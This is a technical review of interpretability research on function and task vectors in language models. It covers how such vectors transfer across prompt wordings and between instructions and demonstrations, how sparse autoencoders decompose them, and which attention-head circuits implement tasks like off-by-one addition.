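Nadaf's *Steerable but Not Decodable* suggests that function vectors hardly depend on the prompt. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight wordings. For opposites, these included "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =", "What is the antonym of X?" and "Antonym relation: X maps to", where X is the query.

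For each wording, Nadaf averaged the hidden state at the last token over 15 prompts with demonstrations, and subtracted the average over the same 15 queries without them:

$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h \text{ with demonstrations}) - \operatorname{mean}(h \text{ without demonstrations})$$

This is a difference between full hidden states, so it involves no selection of heads. Nadaf then added the vector from one wording to zero-shot prompts in each of the other seven. Eight wordings give 8 × 7 = 56 transfers per task, and 12 tasks in six models give 4,032 in all. The table has the accuracies for ordinary Llama 3.1 8B on the nine tasks where steering worked at all:

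| Task | No vector | Vector, same wording | Vector, another wording | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Synonyms | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Capital of a country | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| English to Spanish | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Colour of an object | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Past tense | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Plural | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
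| Capitalising | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| First letter | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Most tasks lose little accuracy when the wording changes. Averaged over the tasks that work, the loss ranged from 2 to 6 percentage points across the six models. Transfer was no better between wordings of the same style, such as two questions or two formulas. When a transfer failed, the vector usually did poorly even on its own wording. For example, the vector from "X has the opposite meaning of" had an accuracy of 0.10 on its own wording, compared with 0.92 for the vector from "Given the word X, the antonym is".

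The loss looks larger compared with the vector's gain in accuracy. For English to Spanish, the vector raises accuracy by 27 points with the same wording but only 10 with another. These figures are somewhat generous, since Nadaf used the best layer and strength for each case.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies changed the format by very different amounts. All eight of Nadaf's wordings are open questions with short answers, whereas Opiełka and colleagues found the near-orthogonal vectors when the format changed to multiple choice. When they changed the language but kept the question type, they too found that the vectors had much in common.

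The vectors also differ in content. Nadaf subtracts the average state on bare prompts in the same wording, which removes much of what the wording contributes. Adler and colleagues' subtraction had a similar benefit for vectors from Gemma 2 2B. Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors keep everything the chosen heads write, including any information about the format.

Probably the most important difference is that all of Nadaf's wordings name the task. "The opposite of hot is" specifies the task without any vector, and Llama 3.1 8B gets 46% of the opposites right on such prompts, so the vector doesn't have to identify the relation. Part of its effect may be to make the model answer immediately with a single word, which could easily carry over from one wording to another. Injecting the vector for plurals into prompts about opposites would help separate these explanations. If accuracy rose about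 as much as it does with the vector for opposites, the vector would not be specific to its task.

The prompts in the "salty" test contained examples of a competing task, which the vector had to overcome. Todd and colleagues' layouts neither named the task nor suggested another, and the vectors lost some of their effect there. A vector that steers well when the prompt already names the task is weaker evidence for a reusable part than one that works on a bare query.

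By contrast, *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) found that in models with image input, task vectors for the same task align whether the examples are text or images. A vector from one kind of input could trigger the right output for the other, and did so better than putting the full task in the prompt. So a large change in the input does not always separate the vectors. Multiple choice may be harder because it also changes the kind of answer the model has to give.

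### Similar directions and similar effects

Opiełka and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare formats, but Nadaf found that it is a poor predictor of whether a vector will transfer. Across all tasks, the correlation between the similarity of two wordings' vectors and the success of the transfer ranged from −0.20 to +0.13, depending on the model. The average accuracy on a task explained 40 to 58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and adding cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. Within single tasks, the correlation varied by task and model. It was +0.59 for the colours of objects in the instruction-tuned Mistral and −0.35 for first letters in ordinary Llama.

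When the task was to spell a word backwards, for example, the vectors from its eight wordings were more alike than for any other task, yet steering with them hardly worked. The vectors for synonyms were much less alike, but steering with them worked moderately well.

The reason is that later layers may respond to only some of the directions in a vector. Suppose that hidden states have three numbers and the layers after the injection respond only to the third. The vectors (3, 0, 0.5) and (0, 3, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.03, but their effects are identical. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, made the general argument. For a small injection of strength $\alpha$, the change in the model's output is approximately

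$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where $J$ is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each number in the hidden state. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, and $v_0$ can be as long as one likes within the range where the approximation holds. In the example, $v_0$ is (−3, 3, 0).

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors from two extraction methods for traits such as formality and politeness. The cosine similarities between the two methods' vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but their effects on the generated text were statistically close. This evidence is weaker than the algebra because two vectors that each have very little effect would also appear equivalent, which may explain the similar effects of two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54.

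Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared representation of the relation should show up as cosine similarity. But a small shared component can matter a great deal while adding little to the similarity, as in the example with three numbers. The near-orthogonality they found therefore does not prove that the vectors have nothing in common. The vectors' effects on the output are better evidence of a real difference, since the vector from multiple-choice prompts produced a bracket where the one from open-ended prompts produced "sweet".

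Similar vectors can also have the wrong function. A 2026 forum post, *The imposters among us: function vectors that ace every check*, describes vectors from Llama 3.2 3B for tasks such as "three months later". When all the examples in the prompts came from September to December, the model still learned the task from them. The vectors passed the usual checks: those from two halves of the prompts had a similarity of 0.99, and injecting them raised average accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26. But 95% of the outputs were a month next to the one in the query, however many months the examples had added. Accuracy rose because a neighbouring month is sometimes correct, for example when the task is "one month later".

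This happened in one model with one family of tasks, so it is unclear how common such cases are. It shows that the choice of examples, and not only the layout, can change which task a vector induces. It also suggests that comparing the model's outputs after the injection with those the most likely wrong task would produce is a better check than similarity.

### Steering without a readable answer

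The logit lens is another way to judge a vector without running the task. Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the lens could not decode the right answer from the hidden state. For each of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the right token was among the ten most probable on more than 10% of prompts.

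| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens does not | 10 | 1 |

The ten cases were the opposite of what Nadaf had predicted. In ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the best vector for capitals gave 88% accuracy when injected at layer 4, but the logit lens had the right capital in its top ten on only 5.6% of prompts, even at its best layer. However, the lens was applied to prompts without the vector. The model named the right capital on only 8% of those prompts, so there may have been little for the lens to detect.

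Nadaf also applied the lens after the injection. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the share of prompts with the right colour in the top ten rose from 1% to 92%. For capitals in ordinary Llama, the share never exceeded 8%. Nadaf concludes that vectors in Llama and Gemma can work by changing attention or the perceptrons without leaving a readable trace.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which would weaken that conclusion. The steering test accepted the right answer anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the logit lens test checked only the next one. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction for the next token, so it should have shown the capital if the vector had made Llama name it straight away.

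Stronger decoders made five of the ten cases readable. Nadaf trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the hidden state, and a control network to predict randomly reassigned answers. A case counted as readable only if the first network clearly beat the control. Three of the remaining five cases involved the colours of objects, where the test could hardly succeed. There are only about eight colours, so either network could put nearly all of them in its top ten without using the object.

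In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found a seemingly opposite result. Across 24 concepts in five models, the logit lens's accuracy at its best layer predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. But each of Billa's vectors pushes towards one answer, because it is the average state on prompts with that answer minus the average on prompts with a different one. Such a vector can work by directly raising the probability of a word, so it makes sense that it works best where the lens can read that word. A vector for capitals can't work that way, since each country needs a different answer.

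## The same task given as an instruction

The multiple-choice prompts still conveyed the relation by example. An instruction such as "Create an opposing term" gives no examples, so the model has to get the task from the meaning of a few words. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended function vectors to instructions to test whether the model represents a task the same way when it is instructed as when it is shown examples. They tested 12 models with 1 to 8 billion weights on about 50 simple tasks, nearly all from Todd and colleagues. Their main comparisons use Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in a base version and a post-trained one. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests.

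### A control without labels to shuffle

To rank attention heads by their causal effect, researchers need prompts that specify the task and matching prompts that don't. When a prompt specifies the task through demonstrations, they can make the matching prompt by shuffling the outputs, but an instruction has no outputs to shuffle.

To get instructions for each task, Davidson and colleagues showed example pairs to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, and asked it to work out the task and write ten short prompts for it. They did this 20 times per task, then repeated this without the length limit. They kept the five instructions that worked best in the model under study and averaged each attention head's output at the last token over 100 prompts that the model answered correctly.

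For the matching prompts, they replaced the instruction with an irrelevant text of about the same length, to which the model gave about the same probability. They used three sorts of text:

| Replacement | Example for "Create an opposing term" |
|---|---|
| Random tokens, each about as probable as the token it replaces | "cabbage(path_info ===" |
| A fragment of Wikipedia | "The adult cattle egret" |
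| An instruction for another task | "Change to past state" |

Davidson and colleagues patched each head's average output into these prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. One of the three controls, an instruction for another task, still conveys that there is some task to do, while the other two don't. That control should therefore favour heads that distinguish one task from another. The top heads differed little between the three controls, and the researchers averaged the scores over all three and over both instruction lengths. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top 20 heads, and they added it about a third of the way through the model.

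### What the instruction vectors can do

In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. The instructions themselves gave 85.1% in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B and 83.3% in the post-trained Llama 3.2 3B, so the vectors reproduce a good part of the instructions' effect, but not all of it. The vectors generally worked less well in base models. They did worst in the base Llama 3.1 8B, partly because the standard rule inserted them at layer 11 of 32, while they worked best at layer 15. Instruction vectors also did poorly on shuffled-label prompts, where vectors from demonstrations do well.

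A base model can follow instructions well and still produce weak instruction vectors. The developers of OLMo 2 7B released the model at four stages of its training. The base version scored 82.4% with the instructions and the final version 83.6%, but the base version's instruction vectors were clearly less effective. The vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and again after preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. So a sum of 20 heads captures less of how the base model follows these instructions than of how the final model does.

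Davidson and colleagues also injected instruction vectors from post-trained models into the base versions. This raised accuracy in three base models almost to the level of their post-trained versions, but in the Llama 3.2 models it had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Where the transfer works, the later layers of the base model must already be able to respond to the vector, which suggests that post-training mainly changed how earlier heads produce it.

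If demonstrations and instructions supply different information, adding the vectors from both should work better than adding only one. Davidson and colleagues added both at the same layer and got higher accuracy than with either alone in every main model except the base Llama 3.1 8B. But adding one vector twice did about as well in some models and tests, so part of the gain comes from the size of the added vector.

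Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the two vectors, since an average can't be longer than the longer of the two. They studied Idefics2, a model that takes both images and text, on six tasks such as naming a country's currency, and used full hidden states rather than sums of attention head outputs. A task vector from an instruction did as well as one from five examples, and the average of the two did 18% better than the five-example vector. They suggest that the instruction defines the task more generally and the examples clarify the format of the answer. But averaging can also cancel accidental features of each vector, so the gain doesn't prove that the two contain different information about the task.

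### Mostly different heads

The top 20 heads from demonstrations and the top 20 from instructions share 7 heads in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two presentations rely on mostly different heads. That is a fair reading, but the overlap is far above chance, since two random lists of 20 would share less than one head on average in either model. *Causality ≠ Invariance* had patched between formats of demonstrations and still found some of the usual function-vector heads.

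Instructions also spread the effect more thinly across attention heads. In the four main models, the top 20 heads identified with demonstrations had on average 2.2 to 4.8 times the effect of the top 20 identified with instructions.

Davidson and colleagues then scored each list of heads on the other presentation. The table gives the average rise in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points, from patching one head on the list:

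| Model | Demonstration prompts, heads from demonstrations | Demonstration prompts, heads from instructions | Instruction prompts, heads from instructions | Instruction prompts, heads from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, post-trained | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

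Heads selected using instructions help more on demonstration prompts than heads selected using demonstrations help on instruction prompts. Davidson and colleagues take this to mean that following an instruction uses heads that also play a minor part in learning from examples, whereas the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions. They saw a similar asymmetry in accuracy when they built mixed vectors, selecting heads with one type of prompt and averaging those heads' outputs over the other type. All the mixed vectors were less accurate than ordinary ones, but those that combined instruction heads with demonstration outputs mostly lost less accuracy than the reverse.

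The asymmetry may have more to do with scale than with the heads. The best heads have larger effects on demonstration prompts, and the pattern reverses if we divide each score by the best heads' score on the same prompts. In the base Llama 3.2 3B, heads from instructions reach 21% of the best heads' score on demonstration prompts, while heads from demonstrations reach 50% on instruction prompts. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the figures are 25% and 28%. Davidson and colleagues respond to a similar concern by pointing out that the median head has a larger effect under instructions. But the median head has almost no effect under either kind of prompt, so it is a poor guide to the top 20. The mixed vectors are open to a similar doubt, because outputs from demonstration prompts may make stronger vectors whichever heads they come from.

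### One sum or many small injections

Pham and colleagues reused this set-up for the post-trained Llama models and added Qwen3 4B. They chose the heads and injected their outputs differently.

To choose heads, they first marked by hand the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". They then traced the answer $y$ back through the network, which credits every attention weight with a share of it. A head's score is the credit for its attention from the last token $S$ to the defining words, whose positions form the set $J$:

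$$\rho^h = \sum_{j \in J} \max\big(R(A^h_{S,j} \mid y),\, 0\big)$$

Here $A^h_{S,j}$ is the attention weight and $R$ is its share of the credit. The method takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt, whereas patching takes a run for every head. On the same graphics card, the method processed about 1,542 prompts a minute in Llama 3.2 3B, while patching processed fewer than five. On average over the three models, the method was about 500 times faster.

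The heads chosen this way gave higher accuracy in every comparison, by up to 19.4 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, translation and capitalisation worked usefully only with these heads. But patching did about as well when Pham and colleagues chose a separate set of heads for each task. Patching seems to find the right heads for each task but miss some of them when its results are averaged over all tasks.

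Pham and colleagues also put each head's average output back at that head's own layer (distributed injection), instead of injecting the sum of the outputs at one layer. If one chosen head is in layer 8 and another in layer 16, a single injection at layer 12 adds the first head's output four layers late and the second's four layers early. Both methods have added the same outputs by layer 16, so any difference in accuracy comes from what was available to the layers in between. Distributed injection was more accurate in all three models and with both ways of choosing heads, by up to 15.6 points, even though the single sum was injected at its best layer.

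This weakens the idea that a function vector is one compact object that the model builds and then uses. The sum still works, often well, but it looks more like a summary of contributions from several layers. It loses their order, which could matter if later heads depend on what earlier ones have written. Combining tasks head by head might therefore work better than adding their vectors.

### Two representations or two routes

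The different heads found for examples and for instructions are not enough to show that the model has two representations of "opposite", because the lists of heads can differ even when the task is presented in the same way. For the same instructions, Pham and colleagues' two ways of choosing heads produced mostly different lists, and both lists gave working vectors.

The controls also differ. Shuffled-label prompts still show the kind of answer wanted, so a head that supplies only that information gets little credit. Random text doesn't show it, so the same head could rank highly when random text is the control. This difference may explain some of the mismatch between the lists.

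The alternative is that examples and instructions reach a common representation by different routes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found good evidence for this in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They looked for attention heads whose output, read through the logit lens, describes the task. One head in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B gives "cities" both after the instruction "The capital city of Japan is" and after the examples "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They searched for these "lexical task heads" separately with instructions and with examples on 17 tasks, and on average 73% of the heads were common to both.

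The contents are similar partly because the same list of descriptive words was used to pick the heads in both cases. Yang and colleagues also ran a patching experiment that doesn't have this weakness. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style, scaled them up and patched them into a prompt containing only "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whichever style the averages came from, but outputs from a related task, naming the currency, did not have this effect. Stronger outputs also led more of the heads that retrieve answers to produce the right one.

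However, the lexical task heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, and they are largely different from the function-vector heads. The common representation therefore can't be the full explanation. Still, together with the matching hidden states found by Luo and colleagues and the transfer into base models, it makes two routes the more likely account for simple tasks. On that account, a function vector belongs to one of the routes, and any reusable part comes later.

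*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used a design that could settle more of this. Gemma 2 2B had to complete three-word patterns in which the last word repeats the first. With no examples, it got 1% right, and strongly injecting a function vector from demonstrations raised its accuracy to 86%. With the vector still injected, switching off nine later heads that retrieve the answer reduced accuracy to 13%, while switching off seven heads from the stage before retrieval reduced it to 65%. The vector could therefore largely replace that earlier stage but not retrieval.

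Repeating the experiment with an instruction vector would show whether it depends on the same later heads. That result would not show whether the model represents the task in one way or two, because any route to "Tokyo" presumably needs the heads that recall capitals. A better test would intervene between the vector and the recall. Researchers could switch off the lexical task heads for capitals and inject each vector in turn. If accuracy fell by about the same amount with both vectors, and fell little with vectors for unrelated tasks, both would depend on those heads. If it fell with only one, the model would have a separate path for the other.

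A further test would be to strengthen one vector until accuracy stops rising and then add the other. Any gain would have to come from something the first vector lacks. Davidson and colleagues ran a rough version of this test as a control by adding one vector twice. This matched the combination of both vectors in some models but not in others.

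## Breaking a task vector into smaller parts

Wang and colleagues split a function vector into one part per demonstration, but each part still represented the whole task. To find out whether "give the opposite" contains anything smaller, researchers need a list of candidate parts, and a sparse autoencoder supplies one. Its encoder turns a hidden state $x$ into a long list of numbers $f$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state from that list:

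$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $f$ is the activation of one feature, and each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either absent or has a positive strength. If three features were enough to rebuild a task vector, their directions would be its parts.

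Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tried this on Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers. They used 23 tasks, mostly from Todd and colleagues' collection, plus three that pick an item from a list of four. Each task vector was the average layer 12 hidden state at the arrows in prompts with 16 demonstrations.

### Why an autoencoder misreads a task vector

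When Kharlapenko and colleagues passed the task vectors directly through the encoder, they got more than ten active features per vector on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. The rebuilt vectors also worked less well than the originals. A task vector combines many hidden states, so it differs from the single hidden states on which an autoencoder is trained.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, worked out what goes wrong when a sparse autoencoder decomposes a related kind of vector, the average difference between hidden states on two sets of prompts. Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. One problem is the encoder's bias, $b_{\text{enc}}$, which cancels components that hidden states have whatever the text. For example,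 ordinary states are strongly negative in the direction of feature 4888, so the encoder adds about 86 to bring the feature's activation close to zero. Subtracting one set of states from the other removes the negative component, but the encoder still adds the 86. Feature 4888 therefore had an activation of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both vectors, so the decomposition mostly reflected the encoder. Making the vector longer did not help, because this does not restore the missing component.

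The other problem is that $\sigma$ allows no negative values. Of the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour, so the vector should weaken them. The autoencoder instead gives these features an activation of zero. It may also activate a different feature that points in roughly the opposite direction, though neither set of prompts normally activates that feature.

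These problems probably affect task vectors to different degrees. An average hidden state keeps the components that are always present, so the bias should distort it less. Function vectors contain only what a few heads write, and Nadaf's vectors are differences, so both should be harder to decompose.

### Cleaning the vector

Kharlapenko and colleagues kept the autoencoder's dictionary of directions but used the encoder's answer only as a starting point. They treated the activations as adjustable weights $\theta$, built a vector $v_\theta$ from them, and added it at the arrow of zero-shot prompts. Then they adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise

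$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x, v_\theta) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

The first term falls as the right answer $y$ becomes more probable. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the total size of the weights, and it pushes a weight to zero unless the feature lowers the first term enough to offset this penalty. In Gemma 1 2B, cleaning a vector took 100 to 200 steps on 24 word pairs, or about 40 seconds.

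Cleaning removed up to 70% of the active features in Gemma 1 2B while preserving the vector's effect, leaving a handful of features for a typical task. In tests that also included Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3, it removed 50 to 80%. Another method, which selects the few features that best rebuild the original vector, almost always did worse. This makes sense because cleaning measures the effect on the answer, while a small error in rebuilding the vector can fall in a direction that later layers depend on.

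But cleaning is also a form of training, and the cleaned vectors often worked better than the originals, so they cannot simply be descriptions of what the model computed at the arrow. A feature that survives cleaning helps the model perform the task, but the model may not have used it when it had the demonstrations. Mayne and colleagues accepted that a 2024 version of the method avoids the encoder's problem with unfamiliar inputs, but pointed out that it still has to deal with negative weights.

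### Detecting a task and executing it

Kharlapenko and colleagues call some of the surviving features task-execution features, because they activate just before the model has to do the task. In prompts with demonstrations, about 90% of their total activation was on the arrows. They also activate in ordinary text. For example, the one for opposites activates on "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" appears.

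To find out what activates these features, Kharlapenko and colleagues estimated how much each feature in layers 10 to 17 contributes to the right answers in prompts with demonstrations, separately for inputs, arrows, outputs and line breaks. They found a second kind, task-detection features, which activate once an example of the task is complete. Almost 97% of their activation was on the outputs of the demonstrations.

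For opposites, the detecting feature is number 11050 in layer 11 and the executing feature is number 11618 in layer 12. In the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", the process would go roughly as follows:

1. At "cold" and "small", the detecting feature activates because each word completes a pair of opposites. In web text it activates on the second half of a contrast, such as "Lower Zone" after "Upper Zone".
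2. Attention heads carry this information forward to the arrows. In the circuit that Kharlapenko and colleagues drew for opposites, it passes through a single feature of the attention output.
3. At the final arrow, the executing feature activates, and the layers after it produce "dirty".

Two experiments support this order of events. Injecting one executing feature's direction at the arrow of a zero-shot prompt, at 15 times its normal length, reproduced part of the full task vector's effect. Removing the detecting features' directions while holding the attention weights fixed made the matching executing features much less active. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. For professions, the strongest detecting feature activates on "journalist" and similar words, so it seems to detect one common answer rather than the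 task.

A task vector can be reduced to a few of these features, but the computation around it involves many more. Kharlapenko and colleagues needed about 500 nodes, each a feature at one type of token, to recover 60% of the model's performance on a task. For layers 11 and 12 alone, 10 to 60 nodes were enough.

### Features for one task and features for several

Kharlapenko and colleagues injected each executing feature into prompts for every task and measured how much it improved the loss, the first term in the formula above. Most features helped with one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. Their main chart makes the features look more task-specific than they are, because they rescaled the scores within each task and set the low ones to zero. The effects were much less specific when they subtracted the features from prompts with demonstrations instead of adding them to prompts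 without demonstrations.

A test on the circuits supports the result in the main chart. The researchers switched off the most important features for one task until performance on that task fell by 70%, then tested the other tasks. Performance dropped mostly on the original task and closely related ones, such as other translation tasks. Disabling the features for "Which language do people speak here?" also hurt performance on "Which language does this person speak?", and vice versa.

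This is compatible with the same attention heads recurring across tasks, as long as those heads write something different for each one.

Translation is the main exception. Tasks that translate out of English share an executing feature, which activates before a foreign-language version of something, and need another feature to specify the language. This looks like a real division into parts, consistent with Laiyk and colleagues' finding that a vector from English–French pairs also promotes Italian and Russian translations.

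Other features are broader than their names suggest. The executing feature for "-ing" forms activates before almost any "-ing" form in ordinary text, as in "connecting with diverse people and seeking out". It apparently represents the kind of word that comes next, not the conversion of a verb. This may be all the model needs when a prompt ends with "walk →", because the verb is already in the prompt. The feature could serve any task with the same kind of answer, so it would not distinguish "give the '-ing' form of the verb" from "give the '-ing' form of the verb's opposite".

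### One dictionary entry per task

Rebuilding a task vector from a few autoencoder directions doesn't show that the task has smaller parts. Suppose the autoencoder's dictionary has one direction for opposites, another for capitals and another for plurals. Each task vector would then decompose into its own direction plus a few general ones, but we would learn nothing about how the tasks are related, because each task-specific direction would represent a whole task rather than a part that tasks could share.

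The way autoencoders learn makes this outcome more likely. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain why with coloured shapes. Six features (three colours and three shapes) can describe any of the nine coloured shapes, but each description needs two active features. A dictionary with a separate feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one active feature. Since training penalises active features, a large dictionary tends to learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

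The same arithmetic applies to translation. Let $t$ be a direction for "translate" and $r$ one for "French", at right angles to each other and both of length one. A hidden state that contains $t + r$ costs $1 + 1 = 2$ with separate features. With a single feature that points along $t + r$, it costs only the length of the sum:

$$\lVert t + r\rVert = \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

If the dictionary has room, the penalty favours the single feature even when the model keeps the two parts separate. Cleaning penalises the weights again, so it has the same bias. The shared translation feature is therefore more convincing, because it appeared despite the penalty. The lack of shared features for other tasks is weak evidence that those tasks have no common parts.

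Leask and colleagues tested the idea by training a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Doing the same to the executing features could show whether "English to French" and "English to Spanish" share a part even when the original dictionary has a separate feature for each.

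The number of features also depends on the autoencoder. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compared three types at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. They looked for features that were regularly active at the last token when the model answered correctly:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
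| Copying what followed a random sequence | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Giving the label for a set of trigger words | 25 | 9 | 14 |
| Completing rules about invented words | 78 | 22 | 20 |
| Translating a word | 27 | 14 | 16 |

Most of these features belonged to one task, and a few recurred in several. The ReLU type found the most features, and they recurred less often. Depending on the tool, the same computation can therefore appear to have 20 parts or 78, and tasks can appear to share more or fewer of them.

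Hoang and colleagues also removed each feature in many prompts and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed. For features tied to these tasks, the changes mostly varied widely from prompt to prompt. A feature that triggers an operation should have this effect, since the feature for opposites should favour "dirty" in one prompt and "cold" in another. But a feature that did something different in each prompt would also produce varied changes, so it is hard to confirm from the output alone that a feature plays the same role throughout.

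### How a model learns that 1 + 1 = 3

Besides taking candidate parts from an autoencoder's dictionary, researchers can choose a task that clearly has two steps and look for the second step inside the model. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the model must add the numbers and then add one, giving 7. This task is unlikely to be common in training data, but all six models tested learned it to some extent, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples.

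They studied Gemma 2 9B most closely, using path patching, a refinement of activation patching. They ran the model on an ordinary prompt ("1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=") and on the off-by-one version. Then they replaced one head's output in the off-by-one run with its output from the ordinary run, but let the change reach only a chosen target, such as a later head or the final output. If the answer moved from 7 back towards 6, the head was helping to add the extra one through that target.

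The heads they found suggest that the model works as follows. At the first "=", the early layers prepare the ordinary answer, 2. The next token is 3, and at that position one group of heads attends to the "=" and records the mismatch. At the last "=", a second group attends to the earlier answers, 3 and 5, collects what the first group recorded, and writes "add one" into the residual stream. The model has already prepared 6, so it answers 7. Ye and colleagues call the second group function induction heads because the arrangement resembles that of an induction head, except that the model carries over an operation instead of a token.

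Replacing the outputs of six of these heads with outputs from ordinary addition reduced accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to ordinary addition with 100% accuracy. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Removing the extra step therefore leaves the addition intact, which is good evidence that the model does the task in two parts.

To see what each head contributes, they injected its output into a different prompt, "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally just repeat the number. They used the six heads and three weaker ones. No single head adds one by itself. One raises the score of the next digit up, another raises all larger digits, and others lower the original number or the one below it. A table with four of these roles and invented scores shows how they add up when the number is 3:

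| Effect of the head | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the next number | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Raises all larger numbers | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Lowers the number itself | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers the number below | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | −1 | −2 | +3 | +1 |

Together, the nine heads push the output towards the number plus one. This is also a small test of reuse, since the heads' outputs came from addition prompts and worked in a copying prompt.

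The same heads matter for other tasks with a similar second step. Ye and colleagues tested adding two instead of one, shifting the answer to a multiple-choice question by one letter, a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet, and addition in base 8. Replacing the six heads' outputs reduced accuracy on all four. Accuracy was still 36% on the cipher and 12% on the shifted multiple-choice questions, but replacing the outputs of all nine heads reduced both to about zero. The three extra heads may be more important for letters than for numbers.

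Base-8 addition shows the limits of this mechanism. In base 8, 25 + 16 is 43, two more than in base 10, but 60 + 16 is 76 in both. A model that sometimes adds two will therefore get some answers right without having learned the rule. On the two kinds of sum that needed a correction, Gemma 2 9B made the right correction only 16% and 14% of the time. It seems able to learn from examples to add two, but not to make that depend on whether the digits carry over.

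These heads come close to being primitives, but only for tasks that involve shifting something along a sequence. Ye and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism extends to other functions. Some of the heads also change what they contribute depending on the size of the shift, while others make the original number a less likely answer whatever the size. One head specialises in shifts of two and helps with shifts of one only by making the original number less likely.

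### Adding any number from 1 to 30

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, found clearer parts within such a family. They gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B five examples of adding a fixed number $k$ from 1 to 30, such as 5 → 12 and 20 → 27 for $k = 7$. The inputs are ordinary numbers whatever $k$ is, so the model can't infer $k$ from the query alone.

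Hu and colleagues used gradient descent to find a small set of heads, 33 of the model's 1,024, whose summed outputs make the model add $k$ without any examples. They then replaced each head's output with its average over all values of $k$, which keeps general information, such as that the answer should be a number, but removes the value of $k$. Only three heads needed their specific output. With the other 30 averaged, the vector still gave 79% accuracy, compared with 87% for the five examples. So most of the heads contribute information common to all 30 tasks, and three supply the part that differs.

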